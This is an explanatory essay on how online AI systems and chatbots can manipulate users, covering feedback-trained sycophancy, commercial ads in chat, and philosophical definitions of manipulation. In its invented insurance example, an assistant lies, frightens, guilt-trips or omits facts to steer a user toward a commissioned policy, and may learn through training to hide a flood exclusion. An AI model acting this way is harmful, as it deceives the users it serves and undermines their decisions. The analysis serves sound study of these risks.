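# Manipulation of Users by Online AI Systems and Its Effect on Freedom of Choice

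## How AI systems came to stand between users and their choices

Online manipulation is the use of information technology to steer people's decisions by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, as the next section explains. The phrase became common in the late 2010s, when critics applied it to targeted advertising and app design. It now also covers AI systems that talk with users, advise them and sometimes act for them. All these cases raise concerns about freedom of choice, namely whether users still decide for themselves and whether they can choose among all the available options.

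OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has over 1.2 billion weekly users, who turn to it for ideas, comparisons and help in deciding. OpenAI was pitching to advertisers. Over 100,000 of them had already run campaigns inside ChatGPT, a little more than eight months after the company first allowed ads there.

### The systems and where they act

Someone choosing a phone contract or a school finds out what is on offer, forms beliefs about the options, weighs them, and then acts. Different AI systems are involved at different stages of that process.

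A recommender system ranks videos, posts, products or hotels by predicting which of them a given user will click on, watch or buy. It acts early, before the user has compared anything, and it is powerful because hardly anyone scrolls far down the list. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so it acts in the middle of a decision, while the user is forming and weighing beliefs. A companion app is a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support. It influences users largely through their feelings, and the decision it can affect most directly is the small, daily one of whether to close the app and do something else. A writing assistant proposes words while the user drafts an email, a review or an essay. People often work out what they think by writing it down, so suggestions that seem to help only with phrasing arrive while the user is still forming an opinion. A purchasing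 agent searches for products, selects among them or buys them on the user's behalf. It can therefore act both at the start of a decision, when it picks the candidates, and at the end, when it pays.

These categories have begun to merge, and one product can help a user from the first vague question to the payment. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities without waiting for a question. A dot can detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, watch for apartments that fit a budget, or find that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it and start a refund request once the user approves. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States can also let a dot make purchases through a feature called Wallet, as Сизов reported in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT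 Plus* (2026).

### Language models, feedback and sycophancy

Chatbots, companion apps and the newer writing assistants and purchasing agents run on language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or only part of one. Developers build the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and slightly adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, after each prediction. To produce an answer, the system picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

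After this stage, a model is good at continuing text but not especially useful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a page of homework. So developers train it further, often on user feedback. People compare two answers and mark the better one, or they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in the product. Typically, a second model learns to predict these ratings, and the developers then adjust the language model so that answers with high predicted ratings become more probable. They also use other signals, such as whether code passes its tests.

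A rating records that somebody liked an answer. People usually like answers that help them, but not always. One well-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A user who has fallen in love with a house and asks whether the price is fair may well prefer to hear "yes" even if the price is too high. If enough ratings follow that preference, the model will drift towards "yes". A later section examines more serious ways that feedback training can go wrong.

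Instructions as well as training shape what a chatbot writes. The company that offers the chatbot to the public, its operator, can place standing instructions before every conversation, and users do not normally see them. An operator can use these instructions to set a tone, forbid certain topics, or favour a product.

### Choice architecture and dark patterns

Long before chatbots, designers knew that the way options are presented affects what people pick. Choice architecture is the way someone selects, orders, describes and presets another person's options. A nudge is a change to that arrangement that shifts choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. Both ideas come from the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts their standard examples, in which an employer makes saving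 for retirement the default or a cafeteria arranges its dishes so that people eat more healthily. Thaler and Sunstein reasoned that designers cannot avoid this kind of influence, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some dish at eye level and might as well make it a healthy one.

Designers can use the same knowledge for other purposes. A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users into decisions they would not otherwise make. Familiar examples include pre-ticked boxes, subscriptions that take one click to start but a phone call to cancel, and countdown clocks that restart when the page reloads.

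A chatbot has a choice architecture too, although it has no boxes or buttons. It consists of which options appear in the answer, which comes first, how much space each one gets, and whether the answer ends with an open question or an offer to sign the user up for the first option.

### Facebook, Uber and Cambridge Analytica

Three cases from 2016 to 2018 did much to turn online manipulation from a specialist topic into a public one. None involved a chatbot, and the evidence of manipulation is much stronger in some than in others.

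In the spring of 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. According to the summary in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, Facebook could analyse young people's posts and interactions to work out when users as young as 14 felt "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". Advertisers could then reach them when they "need a confidence boost". Facebook called the press report misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state.

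Internal messages cast doubt on that denial. Grassley (2025), who chaired the US Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company. In one exchange, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company really could not confirm that it did not target on the basis of insecurity or how someone was feeling. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Wynn-Williams (2025), a former policy director at the company, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years there. By her account, Meta drew on posts, deleted posts, photos and private conversations, added data from brokers, and sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. This is one former employee's allegation. The messages establish only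 that senior staff could not rule the practice out while the company was denying it in public. Neither the messages nor the testimony measures how far any such advertisement changed what a teenager bought.

Uber's practice is much easier to see, because the messages appeared on drivers' phones. Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors, so it could not simply order them to work a shift. Its interests also differed from theirs, because drivers earn most per ride when cars are scarce and prices surge, while the company does best with plenty of cars on the road and low prices. *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017) relays an April 2017 *New York Times* finding that Uber responded by employing hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment with techniques from video games, among other things.

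*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber encouraged drivers to keep working. A driver who tried to log off might read that demand was very high nearby, or "you're $10 away from making $330!", an arbitrary target. The app lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, so that refusing took slightly more effort than carrying on. Drivers could turn this feature off, but it was on by default and came back on after breaks. Maps of busy areas mixed current demand with predicted demand. Some Uber employees wrote to drivers under female names, because experiments suggested that the mostly male drivers would respond more. The case is useful for thinking about freedom of choice because a driver could ignore every one of these messages and go home. The paper supports the charge of manipulation with general research on people's preoccupation with goals,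 and does not estimate how many extra hours drivers worked because of the messages.

Cambridge Analytica is the most famous of the three, and its claimed effect has held up worst. The political consultancy bought data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University who had built a personality quiz that ran as a Facebook app. About 300,000 people used the app, but it collected data on up to 87 million because Facebook then let apps collect data on users' friends as well. Kogan modelled personality traits from the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked". The firm planned to predict the personality of voters who had never taken the quiz and send each of them a message that would work on someone with that personality. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of a model that could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Christopher Wylie, who helped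 found the firm and later became a whistleblower, said its business was targeting people's "inner demons".

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, then examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data from the firm. The ICO (2020) reported to Parliament that the methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", largely free software that any data scientist could download. The firm's claim to hold over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be exaggerated. Its models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them, but were likely much less accurate for anyone else, and internal communications showed that its own staff had doubts. The investigators could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

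Susser and colleagues, writing a year before that letter, thought it unlikely that the firm had decided the 2016 presidential election but "incontrovertible" that its efforts worked at some level. The second claim is too confident given the ICO's findings. The regulator did not measure the effect on votes, so it remains unknown, and there is little reason to think it was large. The misuse of personal data is well established, but the claims of mind control come mostly from the firm's own marketing.

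### What conversation adds

In the advertising cases, people prepared the messages, and software selected who would see which one and when. Uber's prompts worked in much the same way, with the driver's own earnings filled in. If a message didn't persuade the user, nothing more happened, because a banner or a pop-up cannot reply.

A chatbot can adapt its persuasion to each reply. If the user objects that a product is too expensive, the next message can address the price, and if the real obstacle turns out to be a sceptical spouse, the one after that can address the spouse's doubts. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that, unlike older dark patterns, conversational ones can arise during the exchange itself and be tailored to the user and what they have just written. A manipulative sentence in a chat may therefore occur only once, which may make it harder for a regulator to document than a ticked box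 that thousands of people saw. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the influence can build up over many turns, so a reader who checks the messages one at a time may find little to object to in any of them.

Users also confide in these systems. Facebook had to infer a teenager's mood from posts, and Cambridge Analytica had to guess personality from likes, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice will often type in their debt, diagnosis or trouble at home, since the advice would be useless without it. Newer assistants keep such details. For example, Сизов reported that a dot draws on the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT.

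*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested an assistant that adapted its arguments to the user's personal context. The adaptation strengthened the assistant's influence on participants' decisions, although it added no new evidence and participants found the assistant no more trustworthy, competent or correct than before. Asking users how far they trust a system may therefore not reveal undue influence. *AI Watchdog* adds that users often mistake manipulative dialogue for ordinary helpfulness. This is understandable, because good advice is also personal, responds to objections and takes account of what the user has confided. The features that make a chatbot worth consulting would also make it an effective manipulator.

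Language models are expensive to run, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that companies which once described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" are now trying it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. The company reasonably argues that the ads help pay for a free version that people who cannot afford a subscription can use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an ad starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. An advertisement that people recognise as one is not in itself manipulation, but many users have trouble recognising ads. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* argues that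 where a company earns more by steering customers to particular products, their trust in the assistant becomes the means of influencing them.

### An invented example: three insurance policies

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A user who owns a house near a river asks an AI assistant for help choosing home insurance. Three policies are on the market. Policy A costs a little more than the others and does not cover flooding. Policy B is cheap and covers very little. Policy C covers flooding at a fair price, and it suits this user best. Only the insurer behind policy A pays the assistant's operator a commission on every sale, and the user does not know about it.

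An honest assistant would recommend C and explain why. An assistant that favours A can steer the user towards it in several ways. Susser and colleagues observe that, at an abstract level, one can influence a person's decision either by changing their options or by changing how they understand those options. For a conversation, it helps to divide the understanding further, which gives four points at which a system can steer the choice.

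- **Beliefs.** The assistant writes that A covers "all common risks", and the user concludes that this includes floods.
- **Feelings.** The assistant warns that the price of A may go up tonight and dwells on what an uninsured fire would do to the user's children.
- **Judgement.** The user says that A looks good, and the assistant praises the user's eye for quality. Or the user has come to rely on the assistant so completely that "go with A" settles the matter, and the user never compares the policies at all.
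- **Options.** The assistant presents A and B and leaves C out. The user may then hold no false belief about either policy, feel no pressure, compare the two with care, and still end up without flood cover.

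## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion

The owner of the house by the river might buy policy A because the assistant lied about it, frightened them, or made an honest argument for it that they found convincing. Nobody would call the honest argument manipulation. Philosophers also agree on many clear cases of manipulation, but they have not found a definition that fits all of them.

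How people define manipulation affects what they build. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights because each reveals some practices and leaves others in the dark. A designer who defines manipulation as hidden influence will add disclosures to a chatbot. One who defines it as pressure will need a different remedy, because disclosures do little about nagging.

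### Rational persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser and colleagues illustrate the concepts neighbouring manipulation with a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late. The manager can point out that customers shop later in summer, so late shifts bring more commission. This is rational persuasion, which influences people through relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine and reject. If the argument fails, the manager can offer overtime pay. This changes the team's options rather than their understanding of them, but Susser and colleagues still count it as rational persuasion because the offer is made openly and the team can turn it down.

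The manager could also threaten to sack anyone who goes home. This would be coercion, which means using force or threats to change what someone does by making the alternatives unacceptable. Unlike victims of manipulation, people who are coerced still understand their situation and reason correctly about it. Susser and colleagues write that people feel used when they are coerced, but played when they are manipulated.

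Now suppose the manager has no power to sack anyone but makes the threat anyway. This is deception, deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, and Susser and colleagues treat it as one kind of manipulation. But manipulation can also involve only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes.

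A definition of manipulation that included all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion would be far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit tells an employer almost nothing about what the candidate is like from day to day, so it isn't a good reason to hire them, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

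### Bypassing reason

Manipulation may be influence that bypasses the target's reasoning altogether. The best example for this view is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where the words "Drink Coke" appear too briefly for viewers to notice but still lead them to buy one. Such techniques almost certainly work far less well than their reputation suggests, but they would plainly be manipulative if they did work.

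If manipulation had to bypass a person's thinking, hardly anything would count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He can make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his own proposal, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call these tactics manipulation, even though Tonya is thinking the whole time.

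A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation as manipulation, would include graphic smoking warnings that give smokers no new information, and a parent asking a child how it would feel to be treated the same way. Klenk adds testimony, since people mostly accept what a credible source tells them without consciously checking it. A defender can reply that fitting emotions and well-placed trust are part of good reasoning. That is sensible, but it requires explaining which emotional appeals are fitting, which is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

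The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a subtler version, in which manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons and arrange things so that it goes wrong, rather than bypassing it. This describes Irving's tactics much better, but it leaves open whether the reasons that count are those the target would recognise, those that serve the target's interests, or moral ones as well.

### Hidden influence

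Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence on someone's decisions that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Hiding the influence is the only necessary condition. They add that manipulators usually succeed by exploiting a weakness in how the person thinks or feels, and that they do better when they target that particular person's weaknesses.

Susser and colleagues support this view with two stories about martinis. In the first, a woman's friends know that she shouldn't drink and parade the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the second, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. The second decision is better by her own standards. They argue that she would still feel manipulated only in the second story, if she found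 out why the articles had appeared, because in the first she knew what her friends were doing and could take it into account.

Under this definition, some of the cases from the 2010s count as manipulation and others don't. Targeting teenagers at low moments is manipulative "beyond any doubt" if Facebook did it, because few of them would know why they were seeing the advertisement at that moment. Uber's misleading demand maps were manipulative too. But Susser and colleagues don't count the message telling drivers that they were $10 short of an arbitrary target, because the drivers could see how it was meant to influence them. They would count it if Uber secretly timed such messages to a driver's unpaid bills. Readers who think the $10 message was the most manipulative thing Uber did will suspect that the definition is missing something.

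### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

If manipulation has to be hidden, then guilt trips, peer pressure and a teenager's campaign for a new phone don't qualify, because they are hard to miss. Klenk gives two commercial examples that wouldn't qualify either. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know exactly why the house smells homely. A company makes its subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, fully aware of what the company is doing.

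There are also counterexamples in the other direction, where influence is hidden but doesn't seem manipulative. People constantly rely on mental shortcuts they don't notice, often reasonably. Susser and colleagues can exclude most of these cases because they require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. A host who quietly dims the lights so that guests will relax is harder to exclude.

They reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the target cannot resist the guilt, and that a target who can resist but gives in anyway has acted on a bad reason but made their own decision. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a person who knows about an influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

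The dilemma doesn't fit ordinary cases very well. A parent who buys the phone after a week of nagging wasn't coerced, because saying no was still an acceptable option, and the nagging gave no reason to think the teenager needed a phone. Some philosophers try to defend the covertness requirement by saying that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, even if the influence is not. This works for Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while he sets out to destroy him, but not for the teenager, whose intention is obvious.

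Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as necessarily hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, so it becomes tempting to tell users to be more alert when regulators should be dealing with the people who manipulate them.

These objections show that manipulation need not be covert, but covertness still matters a great deal, and Susser and colleagues have a good account of what must be hidden. Cass Sunstein had asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers assume that the warnings are there to protect their health, and they can guess roughly how shocking pictures work. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence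 would be hidden, even though everyone had seen the pictures. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice likewise assumes that it isn't working for a seller. A secret commission makes that assumption false, even when the user can read every word of the advice.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, attention, or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago is again the model case, since he gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona and an unjustified suspicion. The account also explains why guilt trips are manipulative even when the target sees what is going on, because the guilt is still excessive. Its supporters disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle held in 1996 that the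 manipulator must regard the belief or feeling as faulty, while others hold that it must actually be faulty.

The calorie articles are a counterexample, because they moved the drinker closer to her own ideals. Emotional blackmail is another. If Irving threatens to end the friendship and means it, Tonya's belief that she may lose a friend is true, and her sadness about it is appropriate.

Pressure accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms. Pressure accounts don't cover every case of manipulation,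 because someone who quietly misdirects another person puts no pressure on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why people use the same word for both. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty mental state, and pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. This account fits the parent who gives in to the teenager, but it fits Tonya less well, since she may sensibly decide that the friendship is worth more to her than her plans.

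Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. In his view, cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest ones, with no sharp boundary. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Anne Barnhill suggests that when people call an online practice manipulative, it is more useful to work out what worries them about it, and whether they are right to worry, than to settle whether the word applies.

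### Carelessness about reasons, and Sunstein's account

Klenk proposes defining manipulation by how the influencer chose the method rather than by its effect on the target. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. Manipulators needn't want to trick anyone. They use whatever works and don't care whether it helps the other person see the reasons for or against the decision.

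Automated A/B testing is the best case for this account. Software shows different visitors different versions of a web page and keeps the version that sells most. If that version contains a dark pattern, the shop's owner may never have wanted to mislead anybody and may not know the pattern is there. The owner would not count as a manipulator if manipulation required an intention to trick, but can count as one on Klenk's account, because the owner took no interest in whether the page gave customers good reasons to buy and the software chose it only for its sales.

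Klenk admits that it isn't clear what counts as revealing reasons, or how an observer can tell that carelessness explains a particular message. Klenk also admits that all generative AI could be manipulative by definition, since such systems may not aim to reveal reasons to anyone. The word would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) insists that no single definition exists, but offers a broader formula in which manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Covert influence and trickery often fail to respect that capacity. So does burying important terms in fine print, an example from Sunstein's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*. This example supports the formula because nothing in the fine print is false or, strictly speaking, hidden.

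The main difficulty is the word "respect". A passenger who screams at the driver to brake leaves no time for reflection, but nobody would call that manipulation. The scream is presumably respectful because the driver would welcome it, but the formula doesn't include that condition. Susser and colleagues raised a similar problem with an earlier version, which defined influence as manipulative if it did not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for deliberation. How much engagement is sufficient depends on one's values. If it is right to fool a kidnapper to save the victim, then presumably the kidnapper's deliberation was engaged as much as it should have been, so the deception wouldn't count as manipulation. It would be more natural to call it justified manipulation.

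### Do nudges manipulate?

Some patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who thinks the operation is a good idea can therefore nudge a patient towards it by choosing the first wording. The surgeon hasn't lied, and the patient can still refuse.

Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is unavoidable, because the surgeon has to give one of the two figures first. Thaler and Sunstein made the same argument about the cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. The example refutes the argument from inevitability,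 but it doesn't show that the surgeon is like Jones, who was acting against the interests of the person he pushed.

Susser and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend meet neither condition. A nutrition label, for example, is in plain view and helps shoppers deliberate. They are less sure about Minnesota's attempt to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did. The figure was true, but its purpose may have been hidden. Other philosophers judge a nudge by the psychological mechanism it relies on, but they have not reached a consensus on which mechanisms are manipulative. Several add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified.

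Most of these examples are the same for everyone. An online system can choose a different wording or default for each user and adjust it based on how that person responds. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging", and it is much easier to describe as manipulation than placing fruit at eye level.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden, and the trickery account requires an attempt to trick. A chatbot may not intend anything. If it learned to frighten customers because frightened customers bought more, perhaps no person intended it either.

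Philosophers doubted whether manipulation requires intention even before they considered machines. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she has no conscious plan to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get them to do it. Young children also seem to manipulate their parents long before they can form the complex intentions that some theories require.

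In applying this account to software, one can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. One can also say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement emerges from the whole arrangement, much as collective action does, and that no individual's intentions explain it.

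Concluding that software never manipulates seems the least attractive of these options. A customer who panics and buys the wrong policy is no better off if an optimisation process, rather than a person, caused the panic. Under the other options, companies might blame the machine. Carroll and colleagues guard against this by stating that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable the systems become.

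### Four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that a definition of manipulation by AI could include and explain what is wrong with each, but they do not propose another definition.

The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to everything those actions affect, and from there to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. An insurance assistant rewarded for completed sales has this incentive, because its messages affect what users believe about policy A, and those beliefs affect whether they buy it. But an incentive doesn't prove that manipulation takes place, since training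 may never produce the behaviour. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model with random settings could produce a manipulative message by chance.

Intent separates systematic behaviour from flukes. Under the working definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. One formal test they discuss is whether the system had alternatives, and whether its action was at least as good as any of them according to its own goals and model of the world. Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Intent is hard to establish because researchers do not agree on what counts as planning and cannot directly observe how a language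 model represents the world. If they leave intent out, however, they have to call it manipulation when a system tries a harmful message once at random during training.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, but they find it hard to say what users must be unaware of. It might be how the system reaches its decisions, how its developers trained it, or the fact that users are dealing with AI. Surveys are not much help, because people are inclined to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system influenced them. Even the designers may not understand what a model is doing.

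Harm is the property most people care about and the one that depends most on values. To judge it, researchers have to decide what to compare the user with. If they choose the user's earlier self, every change looks like damage, including what a reader learns from the news. If they choose the person the user would have become without the system, they must specify the alternative. For a social media feed, that could be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed, or no feed. Some researchers avoid the problem by calling all intentional influence manipulative, but that definition also covers software that successfully teaches mathematics.

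### Definitions that leave intent out

*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. This definition keeps covertness but drops intent, because many parties shape a model, including the suppliers of its data and the companies that deploy it, and the combined result can be manipulative even if none of them wanted that. Almost nobody is fully aware of how a conversation with a chatbot affects them, however, so the definition may well include a great deal of good advice.

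*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of output that are likely to change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs rely on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage the user's decision-making. A company can apply this distinction to a transcript without deciding whether the model has intentions.

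Klenk doubts that transcripts contain enough information to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that many real conversations mix the two kinds of influence. They mention a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body.

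They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or thinking, whatever the person decides. Outcome harm is any bad result of the decision. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still end badly, for example when someone follows sound advice about a nutritious meal and serves it to a child who turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. Those who regard the calorie articles as manipulation would say they caused process harm even though the result was good.

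El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Many philosophers likewise think manipulation usually counts against an action even when it does some good, although a greater good can outweigh it. Cohen disagrees, and points out that people constantly use mild manipulation to put each other at ease.

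### Five ways to recommend policy A

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the insurance example. In each version below, the operator has told the assistant to favour policy A, and the user buys it.

1. **The lie.** The assistant writes that A covers floods.
2. **The fire.** The assistant describes at length, and accurately, how a family with small children lost everything in a fire, and then recommends A. It does not mention that C covers fire just as well.
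3. **The open guilt trip.** The assistant discloses the commission and says that A excludes floods. When the user leans towards C, it writes that it has spent an hour on this and that choosing C now would be rather ungrateful.
4. **The true selection.** The assistant reports that A's insurer pays claims quickly, answers the phone at night and has satisfied customers. All of this is true. Floods do not come up.
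5. **The disclosed case.** The assistant discloses the commission, says that A excludes floods and that C covers them, and argues that A's faster payments may be worth more to this user.

| Version | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
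| Open guilt trip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True selection | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed case | No | No | No | No | Depends | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Whether the lie counts as manipulation is unclear on Sunstein's account because he wants to keep manipulation distinct from deception. The fire story counts as hidden influence only because of the commission. The user can see that the story is meant to be upsetting, but not that somebody is paying for the recommendation. The whole first column would be "no" on the strictest reading of "bypassing reason", since the user is thinking in all five versions.

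Whether manipulation must be covert matters most in the case of the open guilt trip. Susser and colleagues would have to say that the user was either coerced or moved by a bad reason. The other accounts allow the more natural description that the assistant openly manipulated the user.

The disclosed case is a problem for Klenk's definition. If the assistant discloses the commission only because tests showed that candour increases sales, the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain that choice. By the definition this is manipulation, even though the user has received everything they need to decide well. Klenk also suggests a practical test, which seems more sensible than the definition. It compares the message with the one the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Here the two might be identical, in which case the message would pass the test.

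The same test works well on the selection of true facts, the version that is hardest to judge from the text alone. Any adviser has to leave things out, so an omission doesn't prove manipulation. But an adviser who wanted to reveal reasons to someone living beside a river would have started with floods. Under the scheme of El-Sayed and colleagues, the message as a whole misrepresents the choice, even though each sentence states a relevant fact and would pass as rational persuasion. They class this kind of cherry-picking as a way of altering the choice environment, a group of techniques they rate as an intermediate risk of harm, below deception. The ranking makes no difference to this user, because both the selected facts and the lie leave the house uninsured against floods.

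Finally, suppose that the operator never told the assistant to favour A, and that the assistant learned to omit the flood exclusion from training on completed sales. Susser and colleagues would no longer call this manipulation, since nobody intended to hide anything. Klenk, Cheong, and El-Sayed and colleagues still could call it that. Under Carroll and colleagues' account, the incentive is clear, and one could test for intent by telling the assistant that the house stands on a hill. If it then mentions the exclusion, but omits it for people who live by rivers, it is adapting the omission to protect the sale.

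## In what sense manipulation limits freedom of choice

In all five versions of the insurance conversation, policy C stays on the market at a fair price, and the user could have bought it even after the lie. Anyone who later learned about the commission would probably still feel that the assistant had made the decision for them, though it is hard to see what the user has lost if freedom of choice means having options.

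Philosophers explain the loss in two ways. On the narrow view, manipulation leaves the user's freedom intact but damages their autonomy, meaning their control over how they evaluate and decide. On the wide view, an option that somebody has misdescribed is no longer fully open, so the user also loses some freedom. Both views concern what other people do to one's choices, which is a separate matter from free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on free will usually discuss far more drastic manipulation, such as reprogramming most of a person's mind. Few have asked whether an ordinary guilt trip also slightly reduces free will.

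### Freedom as the options people have

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defended the narrow view in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). In the central passage, which Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they write that a default may push people towards one choice while hardly affecting their freedom, meaning the alternatives they can choose from. In their view, the push does reduce people's autonomy, because it doesn't work by rational persuasion and their actions then partly reflect the tactics of whoever set the default.

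Susser and colleagues likewise hold that manipulation directs people without constraining them. They say it can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen and act for reasons that aren't their own. This is a loss even when the outcome is good. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better. An assistant that tricked the user into buying C would have got them the right policy, but the user would have had no real part in choosing it.

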